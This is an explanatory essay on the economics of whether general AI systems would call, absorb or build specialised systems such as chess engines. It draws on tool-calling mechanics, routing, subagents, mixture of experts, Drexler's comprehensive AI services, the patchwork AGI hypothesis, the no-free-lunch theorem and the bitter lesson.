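# Would an artificial general intelligence use specialised systems? The economics of calling, absorbing or building them

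## What it means for a general system to call on a specialised one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can perform, or quickly learn, most of the intellectual tasks people do. It could do each task itself or pass it to a more specialised system, much as a person uses a calculator or phones a lawyer. Its choice in each case would depend mostly on economics.

If a user asks a general model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to win a game of chess, the model can work out the moves itself. Models on the hobby leaderboard chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* do this, receiving the position as text and returning one move. The best of them play at about the level of a strong club player, though their ratings are provisional. The model can also send the position to Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, and play the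 move it returns. Or it can write its own chess engine. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026), two coding agents (general models that write and run software) built 34 engines in 17 programming languages without being given any chess knowledge. A typical engine in a mainstream language cost an estimated $2 to $30, and the best reached 1900 to 2100 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength.

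A general system, or generalist, is a single AI system with the breadth that AGI implies. A specialised system, or specialist, is built for a bounded range of tasks, whether its makers trained it on data or wrote its rules by hand. Chess engines are a standard example. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark of more than 50 language models, describes them as "explicitly tailored to chess games, unable to generalize". The distinction doesn't depend on size, so a small general model is still a generalist, though a weaker and cheaper one. A call is one request from a general system to another system, which returns its answer to the caller.

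A general system can call a specialist only if there is a channel between the two and the general system can pick the right specialist, brief it correctly and make sense of the reply. Today's models already do this when they search the web, query databases, run code and consult chess engines. Whether a general system would choose to call a specialist also depends on cost and incentives, such as the price of the call, the quality of the answer and who owns the specialist. We therefore can't infer from a model's ability to use Stockfish that a much better model would use it.

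### One tool call, step by step

Developers call the system that receives the request a tool, and the request itself a tool call or function call. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts the average at about four characters of English. Providers charge by the token. The context window is all the text a model can draw on while producing a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. In current flagship Claude models, it holds up to a million tokens.

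Glama's *Stockfish MCP Server* documents a small program that connects Stockfish to any application supporting the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. With that connector in place, a call follows the five steps that OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out:

1. The application sends the model the user's message together with a description of every available tool. Each description contains a name, some guidance on when to use the tool, and a list of its inputs. The chess connector offers seven tools. One of them, get_best_move, takes a position written as a line of text, plus optional settings for search depth, thinking time and playing strength. The descriptions occupy part of the context window, and OpenAI bills them as input tokens.

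2. The model writes a structured request in place of an ordinary reply. It consists of the tool's name and values for its inputs, here the current position. Producing that text is the whole of the model's part: as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own".

3. Software outside the model carries out the request. Usually this is the developer's own application, though for web search and a few other common tools the model provider's servers do the work. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, for at most 60 seconds under the connector's limits.

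4. The application adds the result, in this case a move, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model: the tool descriptions, the user's message, the model's own request and the new result.

5. The model continues from there, either with a reply to the user or with another request, in which case the cycle repeats. A forty-move game takes at least forty cycles. The connector keeps no record of the game, so every call must carry the full position. And since every turn re-sends the whole window, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* points out, the text that the model has to process grows as the game goes on.

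The model receives only the engine's description and result, not its code. Its side of the exchange would look the same if the tool were ten lines of arithmetic, a neural network trained on protein structures or an office full of people. So the question of whether a general system could use a specialised one is largely settled for tasks whose inputs and outputs fit into a message. The model's skill at choosing tools still matters somewhat. Three of the connector's seven tools overlap, and Glama warns that an agent may struggle to choose between them. OpenAI advises developers to start a turn with fewer than 20 functions to improve accuracy.

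### Five arrangements that go by similar names

Words such as "expert", "router" and "subagent" cover arrangements with quite different economics. A general model is *calling an outside specialist* when it sends a task to a separate system built for one kind of work and uses the answer that system returns. Sending a chess position to Stockfish is a simple example.

*Routing* means deciding which of several systems handles a request. In practice the candidates are mostly general models of different sizes. *RouteJudge* (2026) gives the usual rationale, which is that easy queries can go to cheaper or faster models and hard ones to stronger models. Some routers try the cheap model first and escalate only when its answer looks doubtful. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning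 model based on factors including the type and complexity of the conversation. The news site The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to push costly requests onto cheaper models. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, a single model gave Plus and Pro subscribers both the instant answers and the deeper reasoning. None of these examples involves a general system calling on a specialist, because the cheaper model can attempt any task, though less well, and its answer goes to the user without returning to a caller. A router that sent chess positions to Stockfish would be closer to that arrangement.

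A general system can also *delegate to a copy of itself*. Willison explains in *Subagents* that coding agents do this because the copy starts with an empty context window, so a large job does not use up the main one. The copy can read through pages of logs and return a short summary. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter version, in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. The copy may split its own problem further. Anthropic's *Subagents* describes such helpers as "specialized AI assistants", which is misleading because a copy with different instructions and tools is still the same model. Anthropic explains that developers can also run a subagent on a smaller general model, which makes the arrangement more like routing.

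*Building a new specialist* can mean writing a program, as the coding agents did for chess, or fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Each later use of the specialist is a call, though building it is not. Building also creates work that using a ready-made engine does not, such as measuring the new engine's strength. The agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study overestimated the strength of their own engines by 200 to 1,100 Elo points because they played too few test games at too fast a pace. A few of the engines relied on an existing chess library, so agents that had been told to build a specialist had in effect called one.

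*Mixture of experts*, despite the name, is a design for a single network. Some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small gating function activates a few of them for each token. This lowers the cost of inference (running a trained model) because most of the network is inactive for any given token. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers the technique under the architecture of language models. The experts are trained together in one run, no request passes from one system to another, and nobody can replace one expert with a better one from a different supplier.

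A general system calls on a specialist when it uses a specialised system, whether an outside one or one it has built. Routing among general models, copying and mixture of experts do not count. If anything, they compete with specialists, because each can make general systems cheaper or better at large jobs without a specialist. The spread of subagents is therefore evidence against the forecast that AGI will depend on specialised systems.

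### How far the comparison with people holds

The intuitive argument that an AGI would use specialised systems is an analogy with people, who are general intelligences and still use calculators. But people use calculators for several reasons, and some of these apply better than others to software that its owner can copy and enlarge.

One reason people use specialised tools is that skills can take years to learn. Someone who spent years learning to multiply eight-digit numbers in their head would have a skill that nobody else could use. This reason mostly doesn't apply to AI, because a developer can train a model once and every copy has the skill. Another reason is that time is scarce, and this applies to AI in a different form. A person who spends an hour on long division can't spend it on anything else. A model's owner can run a thousand copies at once, but each copy uses chips and electricity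 that could serve another purpose. The scarce resource is then computing power, and the relevant price is its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same machines.

A general system can also be slow at a task. People are slow at arithmetic because neurons are poorly suited to it, and large networks are poorly suited to it too. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters performs some 200 billion operations for one token of a sum that a processor can finish in a single instruction. Enlarging the model may reduce its errors but increases the computation per token. Arithmetic is an extreme case, however. Anthropic lists translation, once a standard job for dedicated software, among the tasks a model can do from its training, without a tool.

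People also consult outside sources for things that intelligence alone can't supply, and an AGI would have exactly the same reason to do so. A model of any size needs a tool to look up a current price or send an email. But these tools provide access rather than the kind of skill a chess engine provides. An AGI that used databases and email but no chess engines, protein models or similar systems would have absorbed the specialised systems in dispute.

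*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) draws a more general reason from research on human expertise. As a task gets more demanding, fewer responses are good enough, and whatever produces them has to become more specialised. Kilov compares a pocketknife, which is useful nearly everywhere, with a corkscrew, which is better at one job and useless for most others. If this comes from the nature of tasks, and not just of brains, it applies to software too. But many pocketknives include a corkscrew, and a general system can likewise contain a specialised part, in which case it doesn't need to call a separate system for that job.

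Kilov also recounts that in 1998 Garry Kasparov organised a tournament for teams of one human and one computer. Kasparov had beaten one opponent 4–0 a month earlier, but with a computer on each side, the two drew 3–3. Six games are limited evidence, but Kasparov's explanation was that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. A cheap specialist can replace much of what makes a generalist strong. Kasparov could not make himself calculate as fast as a computer, though, whereas the developer of a general model can at least try to train it to calculate better.

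### Whether a collection of specialists counts as AGI

Suppose that a language model, a chess engine, a protein model and a few hundred other connected systems come to handle most intellectual work. Some authors would count the whole collection as AGI. Eric Drexler, in his model of comprehensive AI services, treats general intelligence as a property of many coordinated services. On that reading, an AGI uses specialised systems by definition, because it is made of them. Others would count only a single system as AGI. That leaves open whether AGI has arrived, and whether it would keep calling specialised systems once it had. Forecasters who agree on every technical fact can therefore still disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it will use specialised systems.

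In a paper subtitled "AGI as an Archipelago of Experts", Kilov argues that a collection of specialised modules can count as intelligent. Kilov is responding to a 2025 paper by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, for whom intelligence means doing "more with less" by using a few compact ideas, such as the inverse square law in physics, that carry over by analogy from one field to another. "Vast assemblages of diverse calculators" would not qualify. Kilov replies that most human thinking would not qualify either. In a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. They had first read a story with the same solution, in which a general splits an army into small groups that converge on a fortress. When they read the story as part of a memory task, with no hint that it was relevant, only 3 of 15 solved the problem.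 In another version, where the researchers told people to use the story, 76% found at least a partial solution. Experts don't transfer their skills well either. Radiologists, for example, are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Kilov concludes that if brittle, domain-specific skill counts as intelligence in people, it must, for consistency, also count in a system of millions of specialised modules.

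This is a fair objection to making unifying principles the test of intelligence, but it settles less about specialists than the image of separate islands suggests. Kilov thinks that today's language models already work as assemblages of specialised patterns, so the archipelago could lie within a single network that never calls another system. The argument also leaves out learning. A surgeon who is helpless outside one procedure may still be able to learn to drive or keep accounts, whereas a fixed set of modules can't do a task that none of them covers. Something has to notice the gap and add a module, and a system that can do that reliably across most kinds of intellectual work is itself close to being general.

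## The view that broad systems will coordinate narrower ones

Some forecasters expect general and specialised systems to keep dividing the work. They think the most capable AI will resemble a firm, in which one part interprets the request and plans the job while narrower systems do most of it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest version of this view. Others have since added arguments based on cost and the mathematics of learning, but these vary widely in strength.

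Drexler argued against the idea that AI development must end in a single self-improving agent that can do everything. People want AI to provide services such as driving cars, designing spacecraft or proving theorems. They care about the scope, quality and reliability of these services, and about the time, money and effort it takes to get them. No single service needs every skill. Drexler saw little reward for putting every skill into one agent, because the developer would still have to solve all the problems that a collection of services poses, including how the parts coordinate, inside a single system.

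### Why knowledge might stay divided

Organisations can do things that no individual can because their members know different things. Drexler gives the example of four people learning organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. They can learn at the same time because each needs very little of what the others are learning. Drexler calls such bodies of knowledge loosely coupled, and expects machines to learn them through separate, parallel processes too.

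People have to specialise because nobody has time to master every field, but a developer can train one network on chemistry and finance together by spreading the work over thousands of chips. Large language models learn this way. In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean across the whole of human knowledge. Today's general models answer questions in many fields, and Drexler revised his account in 2023 to reflect this. Separate training still lets an engineer test, replace or reuse one component without disturbing the rest, an advantage that doesn't depend on learning speed. Systems from different developers can also check each other's work, and these checks are more useful if the systems don't make the same mistakes.

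*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, makes a related argument. It argues that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for most important tasks, and that knowledge of one subject can't substitute for knowledge of another, so there will be many different AIs and no single one that beats people at everything. The premise is sound, since a deep knowledge of tax law doesn't help with turbines. But it shows only that a system has to learn the two subjects separately, and one system can still learn both.

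Drexler's point about management is harder to dismiss. Coordinating several fields may overlap so little with the work inside them that a coordinator would gain little by mastering them all. Someone who runs a chemical plant, for example, has to know what the chemists need, when they need it and what it costs, but can do that well without understanding the reactions. The argument is weakest where quality is hard to check. A coordinator can test a chess engine by playing games with it, but may be unable to judge a legal opinion without knowing the law. Critics also object that many tasks don't divide cleanly.

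Drexler expects that if a developer builds one opaque system for a job with many distinct parts, the same division of labour will reappear inside it. He cites as evidence a 2017 translation network built as a mixture of experts. Its thousands of experts were identical at the start, but during training they came to specialise in particular aspects of grammar and meaning, though nobody had assigned them any.

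This is good evidence that dividing labour is efficient. But the experts were all parts of one network, so a single system can contain the division. If a large general model develops its own specialised parts for chemistry and accounting, its owner can no longer inspect or replace them, but the model may perform just as well. The argument therefore gives buyers a reason to prefer separate systems when they need to test each part, as they might in medicine, but much less reason when they only want a good, cheap answer.

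### Services as tiles over a space of tasks

A set of narrow systems needs a way to find the right one for each request and a way to handle requests that none of them covers. Drexler deals with both by imagining a map on which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do, so broader services have larger tiles. The gaps between tiles are tasks that no service covers yet.

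The map could also be used to choose a service for each task. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. Drexler proposes training embeddings for tasks and services together, so that each service lies close to the tasks it does well. A task's embedding would represent the kind of work (such as vision or planning), its subject, the form of output the caller wants, and limits such as how soon the answer is needed. The system would compute the embedding of each request and look for the nearest services. This search can be done quickly enough. By 2018 an algorithm running on one processor could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds, and Alibaba was using it to match customers with products. It is less certain that the search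 would be accurate enough, because choosing the wrong service can spoil a whole job, whereas a shop loses little by recommending the wrong product.

When no existing service fits a task, slower and more expensive services build one. Take a request to estimate distances in photographs of Mars. If there is already a service for similar scenes, such as deserts, fine-tuning it may be enough. Otherwise the request goes to a metalearning system, which has learned how to train models for a whole class of tasks. The first user has to supply data, pay for the training and wait. Behind that system are broader research systems, which search through network designs, training methods and datasets for something that works. Each layer handles a wider range of tasks than the one before it and costs more to use. Once a layer has built a service, later requests of the same kind can use it at an ordinary price.

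The whole collection can extend itself to any task, which answers the complaint that a fixed set of modules can't learn. But this relies on the systems at the back, which must themselves be close to general. Drexler expects even these to delegate, for example to one system that recommends network designs and another that selects algorithms. Both sides then accept that something general exists and disagree about how often it does the work itself. The tile picture suggests that it would do so mainly for rare tasks, since frequent ones would soon have tiles of their own.

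### Efficiency and the chess engine

An obvious objection to this view is that a general system can in time learn whatever a specialised one does, while a chess engine will never learn to draft a contract. Supporters of coordination reply that efficiency matters too. A very powerful general system told to win a game of chess might run Stockfish because that is the most efficient way to win, much as a person uses a calculator.

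Chess shows why specialised systems can be more efficient. Stockfish handles only chess. Its programmers wrote the rules into the code, so it can't make an illegal move, and they designed every part of it to help search for a winning one. Any chess ability a language model has is a by-product of learning to predict text. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a tiny fraction of the computing power that a modern language model uses. In 2023, chatbots often lost track of the rules and played worse than beginners, but connecting one to an engine made it better than any human. General models have since narrowed the gap by improving a great deal at chess, but calling an engine is still useful.

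The argument also has a commercial side. A specialist system on the market has already been trained, tested and debugged, often on data that the caller doesn't have, so leasing it can be cheaper than repeating that work. If the combination of broad system and specialists sells well, the income pays for better specialists, which make the combination more attractive.

This view depends on the specialist staying better or cheaper in some way that matters, and chess is an unusually favourable case. As Understanding AI points out, chess is a game of perfect information with simple, deterministic rules, so better algorithms and more computing power always produce stronger play. Translation and running an organisation are different. Nobody can write the rules of good translation into code, for example, and no final score shows which version is better. A specialist in such a field has fewer built-in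 advantages over a generalist trained on a wide range of text. Narrow design can also be a handicap when skill carries over from one domain to another, as it did when an architecture for playing Go turned out to suit chess. The Stockfish example is therefore convincing for tasks with exact rules and easy tests of success, but it is weak evidence about other tasks.

### Scarcity and the patchwork hypothesis

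*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) builds on Drexler's model to propose the patchwork AGI hypothesis, that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. In the paper's example, one agent plans a financial report, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The planner then assembles the results into an analysis that none of the agents could produce alone.

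The economic part of the hypothesis rests on scarcity. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often use a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it would be wasteful to prompt a single extremely intelligent agent where a cheaper specialist exists. They expect this demand to support a market of many inexpensive agents, with routers directing the work. If transaction costs (here, the trouble and expense of putting agents to work) stay high, the network of agents stays sparse and collective general intelligence arrives later. If shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol bring these costs close to zero, the network could grow very quickly.

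Scarcity matters, but it doesn't favour specialists in particular. A business that wants a cheap, good-enough model often picks a smaller general one. The agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools, and Tomašev and colleagues say that the members of such a network may be copies of one base model. A patchwork of that kind would confirm their hypothesis even though its only specialised systems would be the search engine and the code interpreter.

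It is also unclear how long the price argument will hold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind group, conservatively estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. Prices for reaching a given benchmark score have fallen faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year in the studies it cites. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 today would cost about a tenth of a cent in five years. Suppose a specialist does the same job for a tenth of the price, and its price falls at the same rate. It saves 90 cents per task now, but would save less than a tenth of a cent then. The specialist would still be 90% cheaper, but even a trivial transaction cost would wipe out the saving on any one task.

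Tomašev and colleagues expect frontier models to become cheaper but say that specialists may still cost slightly less. A small saving matters only at large volumes, or where finding and using the specialist costs almost nothing. Computing power could also remain scarce. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced AIs may need much more of it, and that research and simulation could take up a large share of new capacity. An owner with better uses for the machines would then still not want to waste them on work that a small program can do.

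The patchwork hypothesis also rested on obvious gaps in what individual agents could do. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could handle software tasks only up to about three hours long. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. As single models get better at long and varied work, fewer jobs will need a patchwork only because no one agent can do them. That doesn't make collectives obsolete. Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AGI to systems more capable than whole organisations, though these groups could again consist of copies of the same agent.

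### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

The arguments so far rest on costs and organisation, which could change. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a stronger claim in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, that specialisation follows from the nature of learning with limited resources. They argue that a system that spends a finite amount of energy on a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, since each task's share then shrinks towards zero. They also draw on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

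Wolpert and Macready proved that any two methods of search or optimisation perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A small example shows a version of this result for learning. Suppose a system has to label eight objects "yes" or "no" and has seen the correct labels for seven. The eighth label could be either, so any prediction is right in one of the two possible cases and wrong in the other, for an average of 50%. This is true of a sophisticated neural network, a coin toss, and a system designed to ignore every pattern in the first seven labels.

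The result holds only because the average includes every possible world, and almost all of those have no pattern to find. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible objects and 2 to the power of about a million ways to label them yes or no. Nearly all of these labellings look like coin tosses. The problems that people pay to have solved are a tiny and very unusual selection, in which similar cases tend to have similar answers and the same physical laws and grammar recur. The theorem is consistent with one method beating another on every problem in that selection.

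The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because a specialist's average performance over all possible problems is the same as any other system's. The more modest lesson for practical problems, which Goldfeder and colleagues also draw, is that a method performs well because its assumptions fit the problem. Stockfish's assumptions fit chess better than a language model's do. Whether one system can do well at most human tasks depends on whether the assumptions that suit those tasks have enough in common, and no theorem about all possible problems can settle that.

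The energy argument has a similar gap. Nobody needs a system to master infinitely many tasks, and with a finite list, each task's share of the energy doesn't vanish. Tasks also overlap, so training in reading comprehension helps with law, medicine and customer service. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share an underlying structure, but they also point to negative transfer, in which tasks compete for the same capacity and learning one makes a model worse at another. Only measurement can show which effect is larger in a given case. The comparison also assumes equal budgets, but a company that sells one general model to millions of customers may be able to spend more on it than any maker of a specialised system could spend on its own.

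Another argument for this view concerns planning. In the worst case, finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal quickly becomes intractable as problems grow. An agent that handles only certain environments and goals can avoid the worst cases by exploiting their structure, but a general system that recognises this structure can exploit it too.

Goldfeder and colleagues use protein folding as their practical example. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, made large gains because its designers aimed its architecture and training at that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it. They reject the suggestion that this conflicts with the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field.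 They say future designers of protein models may need to know less about proteins, but the models will still benefit from specialising in them.

Goldfeder and colleagues make one exception, for a general system that "internally recovers specialization" through routing, modules or dedicated sub-models. This exception matters more than the rule for the choice between calling a specialist and doing the work alone, because a single product with suitable parts inside could both predict protein structures and fold laundry at the highest level. They make a reasonable case that specialised machinery will exist, but they do not show that it will sit outside the general system.

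Their alternative to AGI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is also less opposed to generality than the title suggests. It is AI that can adapt to exceed people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do, and most people would call such a system general. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

### The dispute over whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by any objective standard, since an ordinary computer can play far better. People rate him highly because they compare him with other people. Evolution equipped humans for a narrow range of tasks, and people don't notice its limits because they can't perceive what lies outside it.

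In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. According to Goldfeder and colleagues' account of the objection, a universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment, which nobody claims people can do, while a general intelligence can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis argued that brains are "extremely general" in this second sense.

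Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people lack both kinds. Even if the brain could in principle run any computation, which they don't think is obvious, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis is right about what a learner could do with unlimited resources, but such a learner would have no economic reason to call a specialist. The limits that Goldfeder and colleagues insist on are the relevant ones for a choice that depends on cost. However, they measure their sliver against all possible functions, most of which are patternless and useless. A system that covered only the useful functions would still cover a tiny sliver of the total, and it could replace every specialist that anyone sells.

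### A mathematical case for many agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, accept that real tasks aren't uniform noise, so the no-free-lunch theorem can't show that specialists have an advantage on them. They therefore try to prove that advantage for structured problems. They assume a fixed number of distinct tasks, each with its own pattern, and compare one model trained on all of them with a router that sends each input to one of several specialists.

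In a result called the Average Trap, a model that minimises its average error over several tasks has to compromise between the settings that suit each one best. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number and two equally common tasks, one best served by 0 and the other by 10, and the error is the square of the distance from the ideal. The best compromise is 5, with an error of 25 on each task, while two specialised models would have no error. If mistakes on the first task count four times as much, the best compromise moves to 2, which raises the error on the second task to 64.

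A model with only one adjustable number does face this trap. A large network has billions and can respond differently to different inputs, so it can behave as if its setting were 0 on one task and 10 on the other. The proof excludes this by assuming that each task has its own isolated best setting and that these settings differ. The proof also assumes that each specialist has as many parameters as the single model, so ten specialists together are ten times its size.

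The other main result is that the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with the number of independent quantities in the problem. Ignoring constants, as Liao and colleagues do, a single model facing ten such quantities needs about ten billion examples to bring its error down to 0.1, while ten specialists with three quantities each need about a million between them. But this comparison gives the specialists problems that someone has already sorted and simplified, while the single model must learn as if every combination of the ten quantities could occur. A single network that learned the same structure during training would not need most of the extra examples. Liao and colleagues cite the success of mixture of experts to support their premise, but in that design the router and the specialists are all parts of one network.

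Liao and colleagues' treatment of routing errors is more useful, because it gives a reason to limit the number of specialists. The more specialists there are, the more often a router picks the wrong one. For a neural router, the error rate grows with the square root of the number of specialists divided by the number of training examples, so with the same training data, four times as many specialists means twice as many mistakes. Each mistake also does more harm, since a very narrow system is nearly useless on tasks outside its specialty. Liao and colleagues conclude that the best number of specialists is more than one but finite. That is plausible, although in their formula the error from the specialists themselves also rises with their number, unless each further division makes the remaining tasks simpler. The formula doesn't establish how quickly real tasks get simpler as they are divided.

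Their examples of working systems, such as Codex and Claude Code, are mostly general models in a coordinated arrangement. Such systems may well outperform a single model answering in one go, but they are better evidence that planning, tools and division of labour help than that specialised models do.

### Why the human user may go before the tool

Another argument is that economic pressure tends to remove the human user of a specialised system before it removes the system. Today a person usually operates such a system, deciding what to ask, reading the result and asking again. Suppose an engineer earns $50 an hour and runs a $1 simulation every six minutes. The simulations cost $10 an hour, a fifth of what the engineer costs. An employer trying to save money would replace the engineer with a general system long before paying anyone to replace the simulator. This would also speed up the work,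 since the simulator would no longer sit idle while a person reads the results.

This counts against one part of Drexler's case, that there is little practical need for a general agent when people can direct a full range of services themselves. Directing services is work that requires broad knowledge, and customers will pay to avoid it. Handing that work to a general system helps specialised systems in the short run, because the general system can work without rest and call a simulator thousands of times a day, where an engineer called it eighty times. This protects specialised systems only while they remain a small part of the total cost, because once the engineer is gone, the simulator's $10 an hour may be the largest cost left to cut.

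## The view that one general system will absorb the specialists

Other forecasters think specialised systems are a passing stage. A specialist may lead at its task for a while, but they expect a general system to eventually match or surpass it, and people to then stop using the specialist. In the long run, one general system or a few competing ones would do nearly all intellectual work directly.

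This view holds that a general system can match every specialist at its own task, and that letting the general system do everything is the cheapest way to get the work done. The best-known arguments support only the first claim, though they can be mistaken for support for both. Even a general system that played chess as well as Stockfish would have a reason to call Stockfish if Stockfish did the job for a thousandth of the price.

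### The bitter lesson

Much of the confidence in general systems goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation win in the end, by a large margin. In Sutton's explanation, researchers work as if their computing power were fixed. Over a typical project it nearly is, so the obvious way to improve a chess program is to build in what people know about chess. This always helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the program in ways that make extra computation less useful. Computation also keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, and a simpler method that can use all of it pulls ahead.

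Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving in this way. In chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, though its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Computer vision researchers later replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with neural networks.

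These are victories for general methods, but the winners were mostly specialised systems. The machine that beat Kasparov ran on special hardware and could only play chess. Sutton's lesson is therefore about how to build a chess engine, and doesn't settle whether a general system should use one that already exists. A model that calls Stockfish can use the results of a great deal of search by making a call, without having to spend years encoding chess knowledge. Sutton wants developers to build AI agents that can make discoveries, rather than build existing human discoveries into them. An agent that keeps its chess knowledge in a separate program fits that description quite well.

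The lesson does threaten specialists whose main advantage is human expertise or carefully chosen data. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong some time after August 2025, applies it to commercial products. Every few months, it says, someone announces a specialised AI that beats the leading general models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and a few months later the next GPT or Claude overtakes it. This happened to BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, which *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes as more accurate than GPT-3 on financial tasks but less accurate than the later GPT-4. Such specialists are especially exposed because they are language models themselves, and their makers compete with companies that use the same method and far more computation. A chess engine works differently, so its makers don't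 face that problem.

### Services first, integrated systems later

Deep learning has produced a similar lesson about system design. Developers can build a pipeline, with a separate part for each step, or they can train one network end to end, from raw input to final output. In a pipeline for a robot, one part might identify the objects in a camera image and pass a list of them to a planner. If the list omits the fact that a cup is wet, the planner can't allow for it. Training an end-to-end network adjusts all its layers to improve the final result, so the early layers can pass on whatever information helps instead of a fixed list.

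In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report on AI services, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that end-to-end training had already beaten structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. Shah agreed with Drexler that collections of services would come before AGI, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and work with less computing power. But Shah expected a single AGI to outperform these collections at most tasks once someone could build it. After corresponding with Drexler, Shah predicted that for any given task, an integrated system will gradually replace the services that do it, once there is enough computing power, data and model capacity.

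Shah also drew on evidence about people. Researchers who work in several disciplines sometimes make large contributions by applying intuitions from one to another, which suggests that ways of solving problems transfer. Psychologists have worked for decades to turn knowledge of human behaviour into explicit theories, but people still understand one another far better by intuition than through those theories. Shah suspects that people break large tasks into parts because their brains are too small and their experience too limited to do otherwise.

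Drexler replied that end-to-end training suits a task that forms a chain from one input to one output, but that broad competence involves many such chains. Drexler expected fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek to be loosely coupled, whatever the size of the brain. A participant in the online discussion suggested testing this by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections. Drexler also thought that a single agent looks simpler than a set of services only because its workings are hidden, and that whatever mechanism combines skills inside the agent could also connect separate services.

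Developers could also take a middle course and train separate services together. Another participant imagined a language service used by a keyboard's autocorrect, a translator and several text classifiers. Each would send its errors back to the shared service, which would then improve for all of them. Shah accepted that this was possible but expected the parts to become harder to inspect as they became more integrated, removing much of the safety advantage of separate services.

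Shah's evidence mostly concerns what works best within a single task. A network trained end to end to recognise faces has no separate parts, but it is still a specialist. The success of end-to-end training explains why single networks beat pipelines, but it doesn't show that a network trained on everything beats one trained on a single task. Large language models are better evidence for that claim, because their developers train one network on nearly every subject. Shah also conceded that a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, and limited the prediction to performance, which leaves out price. If services come first because they need less computing power, that may remain a reason to use them after a better system exists.

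In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, gave another reason to expect replacement. His example was a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is very little data to train it on, and past technologies may be a poor guide to new ones, so a narrow system could easily miss what matters. The job seems to need a general-purpose reasoner, and once developers have built one, it could take over many of the narrow services as well. This is a persuasive reason to expect a general system to exist, and Drexler's own scheme also seems to require one for unfamiliar tasks. Whether developers should then use it for translation or chess depends on cost.

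### Faculties that many tasks share

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a more directly economic argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services need similar faculties, combining the services in one system would probably be more efficient than building the same abilities into each. A system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, because nobody would have to keep retraining it.

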